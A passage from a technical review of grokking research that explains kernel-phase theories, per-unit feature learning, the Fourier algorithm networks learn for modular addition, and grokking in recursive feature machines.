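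The students with the temporary penalty reached 50% test accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The speed-up within a pair averaged about 1.5 times. The penalty had ended more than 10,000 steps before the typical student reached that level, so it must have left the network in a better state.

This is stronger evidence for the role of the kernel than the grids are, but the penalty did more than increase Λ. It matched the whole table, which contains many Fourier components. The teacher had also trained on its own random half of the pairs, so its table may have contained information about addition that the student's training set lacked. The experiment did not hold the weight norm equal between the two students either. It supports the claim that early changes to the features can shorten the delay, but does not show that the paired equations explain why.

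### A proof of a sudden end to the kernel phase

Pracher and colleagues' argument relies on approximations once the kernel starts to move. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, prove a transition between two kinds of solution, but under more extreme conditions. They study smooth homogeneous networks whose initial outputs are zero. The initial weights are a fixed vector multiplied by a very large α, and the weight decay λ goes to zero as α grows.

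At first, weight decay shrinks the weights while their direction hardly changes, so the weights at time t are close to αe^(−λt) times the fixed vector. The network's output is proportional to a power of this scale. As long as the scale is large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the labels, and the network behaves like a kernel method even though its weight norm has fallen a great deal. This stops working once αe^(−λt) is down to about 1, which happens at

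t ≈ (log α)/λ.

Lyu and colleagues prove that, for any small c, the network still gives the kernel solution at time (1 − c)(log α)/λ but comes close to a different kind of solution at some point before (1 + c)(log α)/λ. In classification, this new solution satisfies the first-order conditions for maximising the margin on the training set relative to the weight norm. In regression, it satisfies those for minimising the weight norm while fitting the data. Because c can be arbitrarily small, the transition is short compared with the wait before it. In gradient descent, the wait is about (log α)/(ηλ) steps, so raising α from 10 to 100 doubles it.

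Whether leaving the kernel phase helps depends on the task. Lyu and colleagues trained a simple model with 100,000 inputs, only three of which determined the label. During the kernel phase, the model spread its weight over all the inputs and failed on new examples, but it later favoured a few inputs and reached 100% test accuracy. On a second dataset, designed to suit the kernel phase, the model reached 100% test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, a drop they call misgrokking. The experiments of Kumar and colleagues on the initial features showed a similar dependence on the task.

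They also trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97, although the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks because they aren't smooth. With η = 0.002 and λ = 0.0001, test accuracy jumped after about 10 million steps, the same order of magnitude as 1/(ηλ), or 5 million. Larger initial weights or weaker decay delayed the jump. Without weight decay, the network still generalised, but it did so gradually and took exponentially longer. The experiment used cross-entropy loss, which penalises low probability on the right answer and never quite reaches zero, so there was always some error left to learn from.

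Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, show that the slow phase doesn't need large initial weights. They prove that when weight decay λ is very small, training first follows almost the same path as without decay, until it reaches a set of weights where the training loss is at a minimum. It then drifts along that set towards smaller weight norms at times of order 1/λ, which is long enough for even a very small decay to change the weights substantially. Their proof doesn't cover classification tasks that the network can fit perfectly, because without decay the weights would then grow forever.

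One of their experiments shows how a falling norm and a change in the learned structure can be the same event. The model had to fill in a 20 × 20 table from half of its entries. The table had rank 3, meaning that three patterns generate all its entries. The model fitted the known entries almost at once, using many patterns. Much later, weight decay removed all but the three patterns needed to fit the data, which lowered the weight norm, and the test error fell too. The theorem doesn't guarantee this improvement, since it describes only the path of the weights. It also gives no reason to treat the norm and the features as rival causes in this case.

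### Why the kernel phase fails on modular addition

The theorems so far don't explain why the early solution should do badly on this task. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, trace the failure to a symmetry. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, and its random initial weights are drawn the same way for every symbol. A kernel fixed at the start therefore can't distinguish the addition table from a version with its rows, columns and answers shuffled.

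As a simplified case, suppose the network applies separate random weights to the two numbers, and average the initial kernel over all possible draws of these weights. Its value for (a, b) and (a′, b′) then depends only on whether a = a′ and whether b = b′. No training pair matches an unseen pair in both places, so the kernel solution's output for a given answer is a constant plus one number for the row a and one for the column b. In the correct table, each answer appears exactly once in every row, at a position that depends on both numbers, which a sum of row and column numbers can't represent. The sum can at most rule out answers that have already appeared in the same row or column, so the kernel solution needs much of the table.

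Mohamadi and colleagues prove a general version for every kernel method with this symmetry. For some constant C, a kernel method trained on fewer than Cp² of the p² pairs has an expected squared error at least half that of a network that always outputs zero. Gradient descent on the full network has the same symmetry, but the theorem doesn't limit it because it can learn features from the data. For two-layer networks with quadratic units, they prove that p^(5/3) pairs are enough, up to constants and logarithms, if the network fits the training set with a large margin relative to its largest weight. As a share of the table, this falls like 1/p^(1/3), while the share a kernel needs stays constant.

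The theorem explains why the kernel phase needs more data, but it doesn't establish a limit on accuracy. A network that gave every correct answer a score of 0.1 and every wrong answer 0 would have perfect accuracy, but its squared error would still be 81% of the error from outputting zero everywhere. Mohamadi and colleagues conjecture a similar limit for accuracy but don't prove it. They also give no value for C, so we can't use the theorem to determine whether the 30% of the table used by Nanda and colleagues is too little for a kernel.

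Their measurements fit an early kernel phase. In two-layer networks, the NTK changed very little before the network fitted its training data and a great deal afterwards. The same was true of a one-layer transformer trained with plain gradient descent. Kumar and colleagues' transformer had left the lazy regime early, but it used an adaptive optimiser, so the length of the kernel phase probably depends on the training method as well as the task. Starting the two-layer networks from smaller weights closed the gap between training and test accuracy but also made them slower to generalise.

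## How individual hidden units acquire features

The NTK combines the gradients of all the weights, so a change in the kernel doesn't show which hidden units changed or what they now compute. Tian (2026) analyses the hidden units one at a time in *Li_2*, the conference version of *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*. The framework covers networks with one hidden layer and squared error, and divides training into three stages. In lazy learning, the readout fits the labels using nearly random features. In independent feature learning, each hidden unit changes independently of the others. In interactive feature learning, the features that some units have already learned affect what the rest learn.

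### The gradient that reaches the hidden layer

Let F be the matrix of hidden activations, with one row per training example and one column per hidden unit, and let Y be the matrix of labels. Subtract each column's average from both. The readout V turns F into the outputs FV, and the training error changes a hidden unit only through the backpropagated gradient

G_F = (Y − FV)Vᵀ.

Each entry of the matrix G_F is the rate at which the loss would fall if one hidden unit's activation on one training example increased. Its first factor is the error, and its second passes the error back through the readout weights. At the start of training these weights are random, so G_F is mostly noise.

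The readout learns first. If it starts close to zero, then after a short time t it is approximately tFᵀY, while the error is still close to Y. Substituting both gives

G_F ≈ t YYᵀF.

Apart from a constant, the entry for a unit on an example is now t times the sum of the unit's mean-centred activations over all training examples with the same answer. If a unit happens to respond slightly more than average to pairs that add up to 4, the gradient raises its activation on every training pair with that sum, so the chance difference grows.

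This signal fades as the readout fits the labels. Without weight decay, a readout that can fit them exactly drives the error, and G_F with it, to zero exponentially fast. With weight decay λ, some error remains, as in the kernel equations of Pracher and colleagues. For small λ, Tian derives

G_F ≈ cλ YYᵀF,

where the constant c shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider. The signal has the same form as before, but its strength is now proportional to λ.

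The derivation treats both FᵀF and FFᵀ as multiples of the identity matrix. Random features can't satisfy both conditions closely, because the two matrices have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The formula keeps the same form if only FFᵀ is assumed to be a multiple of the identity, which is reasonable when there are many more hidden units than training examples. Tian's main experiment had 2,048 units and 2,016 examples, so the formula is only a rough approximation there.

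In that experiment, on addition modulo 71, the readout weights changed a lot before the hidden weights did. The network grokked with λ = 0.0002 but not with λ = 0. Tian also removed the early phase by recalculating the best readout for the current features under weight decay at every step. The networks still grokked on all four moduli tested, and grokked sooner on the three largest. The error left by weight decay is therefore enough to start feature learning.

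The early signal can also contribute to feature learning. Setting the readout to exactly zero at the start removes the noise from this signal, which sped up generalisation, often by about ten times in deeper networks. Tian concludes that weight decay is sufficient but not necessary for feature learning, which is consistent with the two-layer model of Kumar and colleagues.

### An energy function for each unit

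Each column of YYᵀF depends on the activations of only one unit, so at this stage the units learn independently. Tian shows that a unit's input weights w follow the steepest uphill path on an energy function,

E(w) = ½ ‖Yᵀσ(Xw)‖²,

where X contains the training inputs and σ is the activation function. To compute E, add up the unit's activations for each answer, again measured from their average, and take half the sum of the squares. The energy is high when the unit responds very differently to different answers. The features that emerge are the local maxima of E. Tian keeps the length of w fixed, as a stand-in for weight decay, because E could otherwise grow without limit.

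For modular addition with σ(x) = x², a short calculation shows what these maxima look like. On the pair (a, b), the unit computes (u_a + v_b)², where u and v are its weights for the first and second number. Over the full table, the terms u_a² and v_b² contribute equally to every answer, so only the product u_a v_b matters. Now write u and v as sums of waves (sines and cosines) across the p possible numbers, and let A_k and B_k be the sizes of their waves at frequency k. The energy is proportional to

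Σ_k A_k² B_k².

If the squares of all the sizes add up to 1, a unit with a single frequency and A_k = B_k scores ¼. Dividing the same total equally between two frequencies gives ⅛. Tian proves that each local maximum has a single frequency for odd moduli, and gives a similar result for other group operations, such as composing permutations.

These features also require fewer units than memorisation. In a version of the model with complex-valued weights, 2p − 2 units are enough to reproduce the whole table. For p = 71, that is 140 units, compared with 5,041 if each unit memorised one pair.

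### Which frequency a unit learns

There is a local maximum for every frequency, so what decides which one a unit reaches? According to He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, it is the unit's random starting weights. Their theory covers units with σ(x) = x² that start small and train on the full table. For one frequency in one unit, let A be the size of the wave in the input weights and C the size of the wave in the output weights. Squaring a wave doubles its phase (its horizontal shift), so the two layers match when the output phase is twice the input phase. Let D be the mismatch. Early in training,

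dA/dt ≈ 2pAC cos D

dC/dt ≈ pA² cos D.

At the same time, D shrinks towards zero, faster when the waves are larger. No other frequency appears in these equations, so all the frequencies in a unit grow in parallel, and the one that gets ahead comes to dominate. Small leads widen quickly because larger waves grow proportionally faster. If two frequencies have no mismatch and A = √2 C, a ratio that the equations preserve, and one starts 25% larger, it will be 3.5 times as large as the other by the time it has grown tenfold. He and colleagues prove that if all frequencies start at the same size, the one with the smallest mismatch very probably comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism.

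Another run, which used ReLU units and strong weight decay and was trained on 75% of the table modulo 23, grokked. When the network had fitted its training data, test accuracy was already about 70%, but only because the network treated (a, b) and (b, a) identically. It failed completely on pairs it had seen in neither order.

By then, at about step 2,200, a dominant frequency had begun to emerge in individual units, mixed with noise at other frequencies. The dominant frequencies then kept growing while the others faded, which He and colleagues attribute to weight decay, and the test loss fell sharply. The weight norm was still rising during this period and began to fall only around step 10,000, when test accuracy was close to 100%. The hidden features in this run therefore began to form during memorisation, earlier than a strict lazy stage would allow. Tian's early signal could account for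 this, since it doesn't require the readout to have finished fitting the labels.

### Data, learning rate and output scale

The energy function uses only the training pairs. Leaving pairs out of the table makes its sums uneven, which can remove the single-frequency maxima. Tian proves that a random sample of order p log p pairs preserves these maxima with high probability. This is roughly the number of random pairs needed for every answer to appear at least once.

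A set of p log p pairs makes up (log p)/p of the table, so the share needed should fall by a factor of about 3.6 between p = 23 and p = 127. In Tian's experiments, the boundary between memorisation and generalisation followed this trend for prime and composite moduli and for several other groups. Mohamadi and colleagues had proved that p^(5/3) pairs are enough for a network that fits its data with a large margin to generalise. Tian's requirement grows more slowly with p, but the theorem behind it guarantees only that the right maxima exist, not that training reaches them.

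It also leaves out the constant in front of p log p, which is not small. With p = 127 and 3,225 training pairs, about five times p log p, whether the network generalised still depended on the learning rate. Networks trained at rates of 0.001 and 0.002 learned Fourier features and generalised. At 0.005, the network learned features with much higher energy that did not generalise. When data are scarce, the highest maxima can be features that respond to particular training pairs, and large steps can move a unit away from a lower maximum that generalises. Further training doesn't help in this case. It can help in the plateau, where the readout has overfitted but the features can still improve.

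Tian therefore recommends a high learning rate at first, to fit the readout quickly, and a lower one during feature learning if data are limited. The weight decay λ sets the strength of the late signal, so feature learning time should scale as 1/λ, as in the theory of Pracher and colleagues.

The formulas allow a larger output scale α to either speed up or delay grokking, because it strengthens the early signal but weakens the signal left by weight decay in proportion to 1/α². Tian cites Kumar and colleagues as finding that a larger α speeds up grokking, but it lengthened the delay in Kumar and colleagues' two-layer model.

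### Turning to missing features

The independent stage ends when the units' activations are no longer close to random. If two units become similar, the readout can use either, and the gradient for each now includes the other's activation with a negative sign, an effect Tian calls repulsion.

Once some units have learned a frequency, the readout can use them to produce that component of the labels, which removes most of it from the error. For σ(x) = x², Tian proves that the energy function then has local maxima only at the frequencies that are still missing, so units that have not yet settled move towards those frequencies.

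Several hidden units can learn the same feature, which matters most in small networks. Addition modulo 71 has 35 frequencies. If each unit independently learned one of them, with equal probability, a network would need about 145 units on average to cover them all. Tian argues that the Muon optimiser reduces this number. Muon splits the gradient of a weight matrix into separate directions and gives them all the same strength. Units that share a frequency have similar gradients, so Muon weakens their common direction relative to rarer ones. In a simplified model where units learn one after another, the average falls from 145 to about 63 for one of the starting distributions that the proof covers.

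In Tian's experiments, Muon reached a lower test loss than the Adam optimiser when there were few hidden units. *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking* (2025) reports faster grokking with Muon. *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking* (2026) describes switching parts of Muon on and off in a one-layer transformer learning addition modulo 97. Muon's per-matrix scale factor made no difference, so the equalising step is the more likely source of any benefit. Counting the frequencies that the units learn under each optimiser would test Tian's explanation directly.

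### Measurements during training

In *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, Xu (2026) repeated Tian's main experiment with 15 random starts. Training accuracy reached 100% by epoch 25. Test accuracy passed 50% only with weight decay, at a median of epoch 102.

Xu then checked Tian's rule for repulsion, which gives the sign of the interaction between two units from the overlap between the parts of their activations that the other units can't reproduce. Among the 200 most similar pairs of units, the rule held for 86.5% at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. With ReLU units it reached 100%. Xu takes this as confirmation of the theorem, but the rule is an identity of matrix algebra, so it holds for any activations, including random ones. In the version Xu computed, the overlap is exactly −λ² times the interaction, so the exceptions presumably come from numerical error.

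The median similarity among the 200 most similar pairs of units rose from 0.20 at epoch 50 to 0.64 at epoch 300, so repulsion did not keep these units apart. With 2,048 units and only 35 frequencies, many units have to share a frequency.

In another test, Xu looked for a sign of feature learning in the updates to the hidden weights. Xu compared the second and third eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between updates from the most recent 20 epochs. A large gap between these eigenvalues, or eigengap, means that recent updates lie almost entirely in two directions. The ratio of the second eigenvalue to the third rose rapidly in all 15 runs with weight decay and in none of the 15 without it. It later reached about 300 with weight decay, compared with 1.3 without.

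The separation is clean, but the rise came about 35 epochs after test accuracy had reached 99%, so it can't predict or explain generalisation. The rise also didn't occur in any of the 15 ReLU runs, although those networks grokked. With windows of 5 or 10 epochs, the detector gave false alarms in the runs without weight decay.

A third measure compared the pattern of similarities between training examples in the hidden layer with the pattern expected from random features. In 20 runs that grokked with σ(x) = x², the measure passed a fixed threshold 79 to 154 epochs before test accuracy reached 50%, which fits the claim that features change first. But in a larger set of 60 runs, it always passed the threshold between about epochs 11 and 25, even in networks that never generalised.

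Xu also varied the weight decay. Reducing it 20-fold, from 0.0002 to 0.00001, increased the time to 50% test accuracy about 11-fold, from epoch 101 to epoch 1,094. The direction agrees with Tian's prediction, but the increase is smaller than 1/λ implies, and the slowest setting had only one run. Raising the weight decay above 0.0002 did not speed up learning further.

### Sudden specialisation

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) describes units that change abruptly. A first-order phase transition is a sudden switch between two distinct states, such as vapour and liquid water. When vapour is compressed enough, the liquid state becomes equally favourable and droplets form. The droplets lower the pressure on the remaining vapour and stop it from condensing all at once, so vapour and droplets can coexist over a range of volumes.

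Each hidden unit in the network corresponds to a small region of vapour. Let Φ be the overlap between a unit's weights and the direction that matters for the task. Before the transition, the most probable value of Φ is zero for every unit. The units can still learn gradually, as their weights vary more widely along that direction. At the transition, a separate value far from zero becomes equally probable, and a fraction of the units take it. These specialised units reduce the error, which reduces the pressure on the others to specialise. As the amount of data increases or the noise decreases, all the units eventually specialise.

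Gradual growth and a first-order transition can produce the same average overlap Φ, so only the distribution of Φ across units distinguishes them. If 10% of the units have Φ = 1 and the rest have Φ = 0, the average is 0.1, the same as if every unit had Φ = 0.1.

Rubin and colleagues tested this with a target made of a linear function and a weaker cubic function of the same direction. They trained 200 networks, initially with 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples, and varied the amount of noise in training. As they scaled up the network and the data, the transition to learning the cubic part became sharper. The distribution of Φ had the extra peaks the theory predicts. An infinitely wide network with a fixed kernel would need about 500,000 examples to learn the cubic part. Rubin and colleagues suggest that the easily learned linear part reveals the direction, which the units then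 reuse.

In numerical solutions of the theory's equations for modular addition with p = 401, the error fell by 30% over the range of noise where both kinds of unit coexist. The calculation uses the whole addition table, so it has no separate test set. It also includes an extra penalty on the weights that makes the equations easier to solve.

*A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025), a later statistical-physics account, also finds an abrupt onset, this time at a critical dataset size. In its model, units that have begun to align with the target then receive disproportionately large updates. Montanari and Wang also found a data threshold, but they derived theirs from the path of gradient descent.

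### Agreement and assumptions

In all of these accounts, feature learning is self-reinforcing because a unit that already responds to something useful is pushed more strongly in that direction. Tian also agrees with Rubin and colleagues that learned features reduce the error that drives further learning. In all three theories, each unit trained on modular addition learns a single frequency, and these units are the building blocks of the Fourier algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found.

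The theories differ on how a unit acquires its feature. In those of Tian and of He and colleagues, the gradient moves a unit steadily from its random start towards a feature. In the mixed phase of Rubin and colleagues, an unspecialised unit is already in a stable state and would have to cross a barrier to leave it, so noise should matter more. Their theory can't predict how long this takes, because it assumes that noisy training has continued until the distribution of weights no longer changes. The sudden change occurs between networks trained with different amounts of noise or data, and need not occur suddenly within one run. The theory is therefore weaker evidence about how long the plateau lasts than about which features a network eventually learns.

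The other two theories do describe change over time, but under narrow conditions. The growth equations of He and colleagues apply to training on the full table, which leaves no unseen pairs, so they rely on experiments to explain grokking. Tian's energy function applies to any input, but the results about its maxima require a group operation. The framework also has no formula for the time between stages.

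All three theories focus on networks with one hidden layer. Tian sketches an extension to deeper networks in which the lowest layer learns first, because the layers above it initially receive only random features. In experiments with up to four layers, the lowest layer learned distorted waves, and the delay before generalisation grew as layers were added.

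## What the generalising representation looks like in modular addition

The first layer of a network trained on these tables usually assigns each number a vector, called its embedding. The embeddings start out random, so at first they contain no trace of arithmetic. Liu, Kitouni and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) that generalisation goes with a particular arrangement of these vectors. Their simplest case is ordinary addition, where the numbers don't wrap round. The network adds two embeddings and passes the result to a decoder, a small network that outputs the answer:

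(a, b) → Dec(E_a + E_b).

The decoder receives only the sum of the embeddings. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 but not 5 + 9. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same vector in both cases, so a network that has learned 6 + 8 also gets 5 + 9 right. Four embeddings related in this way form a parallelogram.

### Counting parallelograms

Liu and colleagues define the representation quality index as the share of possible parallelograms that the embeddings form, within a small tolerance. Any two pairs of numbers with the same sum define a possible parallelogram. Random embeddings score about 0, and embeddings spaced evenly along a line score 1.

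With the numbers 0 to 3, there are ten pairs (ignoring order) and three possible parallelograms, all of them flat:

- E₀ + E₂ = 2E₁
- E₀ + E₃ = E₁ + E₂
- E₁ + E₃ = 2E₂

Embeddings at positions 0, 1, 5 and 7 on a line satisfy none of these equations, so the index is 0. Positions 0, 1, 2 and 4 satisfy only the first, so the index is ⅓. Positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 satisfy all three, so the index is 1.

Suppose the training set is (0, 2), (1, 1), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3), and the decoder never gives the same output for two different vectors. The first two pairs both have the answer 2, so fitting them requires the first equation. The next two both have the answer 3, so fitting them requires the second. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the third. The unseen pair (2, 2) therefore produces the same vector as (1, 3), so the network correctly outputs 4. Each of the other four pairs,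 such as (0, 0), has a sum that no other pair shares, so the network can't learn its answer from other pairs.

This argument assumes that the decoder does not map unrelated vectors to the same answer. A flexible decoder can do so, and can therefore fit the training set even if the embeddings form no parallelograms. Trained networks usually formed fewer parallelograms than their training sets implied under this assumption.

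With one-dimensional embeddings, the parallelograms predicted the network's accuracy well. The index is too strict in higher dimensions, because embeddings that are evenly spaced in one dimension and random in the rest score about 0, even though the decoder can learn to ignore the random dimensions.

### The critical amount of data

To predict when the embeddings become ordered, Liu and colleagues replace the real training process with a simpler one, which they call an effective theory. The decoder disappears, and the embeddings follow the gradient of

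ℓ = (average of |E_a + E_b − E_c − E_d|²) / Σ|E_k|²,

where the average covers the parallelograms that the training set implies. Under this loss, the embeddings can't all shrink to zero.

The departures from a perfect arrangement then decay exponentially, each at its own rate. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching all the embeddings together leaves every parallelogram intact. The third-smallest rate, λ₃, sets the timescale at 1/(ηλ₃) steps for a learning rate η. If λ₃ is also zero, the training set allows an arrangement other than even spacing, and nothing pushes the embeddings towards the line.

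The numbers 0 to 9 form 55 pairs. λ₃ is usually zero when the training set contains less than about 40% of them (22 pairs), and it grows with more data. In real networks, the time to reach a quality index of 0.95 showed a transition at about the same fraction and fell as the training set grew. The predicted times matched the measured ones only roughly.

The theory explains how long the embeddings take to become ordered. It can't explain a plateau on its own, because without a decoder there is no memorisation for generalisation to lag behind.

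### Four phases of learning

Liu and colleagues therefore varied the training settings of the embeddings and the decoder separately. They sorted the runs into four phases by when accuracy passed 90%, with a limit of 100,000 steps:

- Comprehension: training and test accuracy both pass 90%, less than 1,000 steps apart.
- Grokking: both pass 90%, but at least 1,000 steps apart.
- Memorisation: only training accuracy passes 90%.
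- Confusion: neither does.

A fast decoder led to memorisation when combined with slow embeddings, and to confusion under very strong weight decay. Grokking occurred in a strip between comprehension and memorisation. The boundary between grokking and comprehension is a convention, since gaps of 900 and 1,100 steps may well have the same cause.

### From a line to a circle

A network can't solve modular addition with embeddings that form exact parallelograms. The parallelograms would again force the embeddings to be evenly spaced along a line, but because addition is modulo p, p equal steps must lead back to the starting point. Only a step of zero does this, which would make all the embeddings identical.

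When a network generalises on modular addition, its number embeddings form a circle. Liu and colleagues trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted the two directions in which its embeddings varied most. After 1,000 steps, the network had fitted the training set, but the plot showed no structure. By step 20,000, test accuracy was near 100% and the embeddings lay on a circle.

Adding two points on a circle gives a vector whose direction depends on the answer and whose length depends on how far apart the points are. Pairs with the same answer therefore give vectors along one line through the centre, and a decoder can learn to treat each line as one answer. However, if the two points are almost opposite each other, the vector is close to zero and its direction is hard to determine. Multiplying coordinates instead of adding them avoids this problem.

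### The Fourier algorithm

The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed does multiply them. Its algorithm for addition modulo 113 has three steps:

1. The embedding turns each number n into cos(wn) and sin(wn) for a few frequencies w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number. This places n on a circle at angle wn.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine products of these values to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
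3. For each possible answer c, the readout computes cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), and adds up the results for all the frequencies.

The third step is linear because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights for each c. Every cosine in the final sum equals 1 when c is the right answer.

In their main run, the network used k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Take 50 + 80, which is 130, or 17 modulo 113. At k = 14, each step from one number to the next turns the angle by 14 × 360/113, or about 44.6°. That puts 50 at 70.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The angles add up to 398.2°, which is the same as 38.2°, the angle of 17. The network works with the coordinates, which are (0.34, 0.94) for 50 and (0.85, −0.53) for 80. The second step gives

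cos: 0.34 × 0.85 + 0.94 × 0.53 = 0.79

sin: 0.94 × 0.85 − 0.34 × 0.53 = 0.62,

and these are the coordinates of 17. If all five frequencies have equal weight, four of the possible answers get these scores:

| Answer c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
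| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

With frequency k = 14 alone, 17 and 25 are almost indistinguishable because eight steps of 44.6° make nearly a full turn, but at k = 35 they are almost opposite. With all five frequencies, no wrong answer scores above 2.59, well below the correct answer's score.

Nanda and colleagues tested this description by removing parts of the network's computation. When they removed the ten hidden-layer directions that carry the answer, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing at random. When they kept only the components of the output at the key frequencies, the test loss fell by 70%, so the rest of the output was mostly noise.

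Four more runs with different random starts learned the same algorithm, each with three or four frequencies, which differed between runs. Networks trained on 60% or more of the table also learned this algorithm, but they generalised without a plateau. The Fourier representation therefore doesn't depend on grokking. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) also found that networks trained on addition modulo 31 rely on a small set of input frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that showing Fourier features can represent the table doesn't explain why training finds them, a question that Tian's energy function addresses.

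### How imperfect units add up

Single hidden units don't compute clean products. He and colleagues explain how a layer of them can still give the right answer. Take a unit that squares its input, with frequency w and phase φ. It computes

(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ))².

Expanding the square gives the useful term cos(w(a + b) + 2φ), along with terms that depend on a alone, b alone or a − b. The unit's output weight for answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), with the doubled phase that training produces. If the phases of many such units are spread evenly round the circle, most of the unwanted terms cancel, and the average output for c is

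½ cos(w(a + b − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2a − c)) + ¼ cos(w(2b − c)).

Two errors remain after the cancellation. They are peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 50 + 80, they are at 100 and 47. With enough frequencies, the peak at the right answer is still the highest. He et al. describe the cancellation as a majority vote. In their experiments with 512 ReLU units and p = 23, the units covered all 11 frequencies and the phases were nearly evenly spread. Nanda et al.'s transformer used only 5 of its 56 possible frequencies, so networks can differ a lot in how many they use.

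### Restricted loss, excluded loss and Fourier concentration

Once the algorithm is known, researchers can look for it at earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues write the network's outputs on all 113² pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, and then compute two losses:

- Restricted loss keeps only the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the Fourier algorithm works well on its own.
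- Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and keeps everything else, using only training pairs. It is low if the network can fit its training set without the Fourier algorithm.

They also use the Gini coefficient to measure Fourier concentration, which is how unevenly the weights are distributed over the frequencies. The coefficient is 0 if all the frequencies are equally strong and close to 1 if a single one dominates. If five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the rest were zero, it would be 0.91.

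These measures divide the main run into three phases. During memorisation, which lasts until epoch 1,400, the training loss and the excluded loss fall together while the restricted loss stays high, so the network is fitting the training data without the key frequencies.

Circuit formation lasts from epoch 1,400 to 9,400. The training and test losses stay flat, but the excluded loss rises and the restricted loss begins to fall. The network comes to depend on the Fourier algorithm even for pairs it had already memorised.

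During the clean-up phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the test loss drops, Fourier concentration rises sharply and the sum of squared weights falls steeply. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, which favours the Fourier algorithm because it needs smaller weights than memorisation.

The two losses are good evidence that the plateau is a period of gradual replacement, but the evidence from Fourier concentration is weaker. Nanda and colleagues also trained networks with dropout instead of weight decay. Dropout randomly switches off hidden units during training. Two of these networks reached test losses below 10⁻⁸ with Fourier concentrations of only about 0.25 in their embeddings, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the networks trained with weight decay. A network can therefore generalise without concentrating its embedding on a few frequencies, and the sharp rise in concentration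 in the main run may be largely due to weight decay.

### Grokking without gradient descent

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking on modular arithmetic in a system with no hidden layers, backpropagation or weight decay. They used a recursive feature machine, which repeats two steps:

1. Fit the training set exactly by kernel regression, with a kernel such as K(x, x′) = (xᵀMx′)². The matrix M starts as the identity.
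2. Compute the average gradient outer product of the fitted function, take its square root and use the result as the new M.

The average gradient outer product is

G = (1/n) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)J(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where n is the number of training examples and the columns of J(x) are the gradients of the outputs with respect to the input x. The NTK uses gradients with respect to the weights instead. G records which directions in the input affect the outputs. For example, the function f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ of three inputs has the gradient (1, 2, 0) everywhere, so

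xᵀGx′ = (x₁ + 2x₂)(x₁′ + 2x₂′).

A kernel built from this G does not depend on x₃ and compares two inputs only by the combination of coordinates that affects the output. Each round of the machine therefore gives the next round better features.

On arithmetic modulo 61, the training loss was zero in every round. For about eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss hardly moved, while M gradually developed a striped pattern. Test accuracy then rose quickly to 100%.

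The stripes are in the block of M that links the first number to the second. For addition, this block becomes circulant, meaning that its entry for two numbers depends only on their difference modulo p. Write g for this dependence. For pairs (a, b) and (a′, b′) with no number in common, xᵀMx′ is then, apart from a constant,

g(a − b′) + g(a′ − b).

If the two pairs have the same sum, a − b′ equals a′ − b modulo p, so the two terms are identical. Unless g is constant, the squared sum of two identical terms is larger on average than that of two unrelated terms, so the kernel assigns higher similarity on average to pairs with the same answer. When M is the identity, the kernel has the symmetry that limits kernels in Mohamadi and colleagues' theorem.

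This argument works for almost any g, and the experimental results are consistent with this. When Mallinar and colleagues transformed the inputs with a random circulant block, an ordinary kernel method trained on them outperformed the recursive feature machine. The transformation also helped neural networks. With 17.5% of the table as training data, networks trained on transformed inputs reached 100% test accuracy within several hundred epochs, while networks trained on the original inputs failed to do so in 3,000. This is direct evidence that the features matter, although the transformation also gives the network information about the cyclic order of the numbers, which it would otherwise have to learn from the data.

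Circulant matrices also connect the machine to the Fourier algorithm, because multiplying a wave by a circulant matrix gives a wave of the same frequency. Mallinar and colleagues prove that a quadratic kernel with suitable circulant blocks computes exactly the Fourier algorithm. Unlike the machine in their experiments, the proof assumes the full table and a separate M for each answer. Because the full table leaves no unseen pairs, the theorem identifies the function the kernel learns but doesn't explain generalisation from part of the table.

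### What the kernel result rules out

In the theory of Pracher and colleagues, leftover training error drives feature learning, but the recursive feature machine has none. Its features still improve because the second step uses the gradients of the fitted function, which are not zero even when the fit is perfect. It also doesn't move from a lazy to a rich regime, because M changes from the first round. Mallinar and colleagues conclude that neither that transition nor the size of the weights can be a general explanation of grokking.

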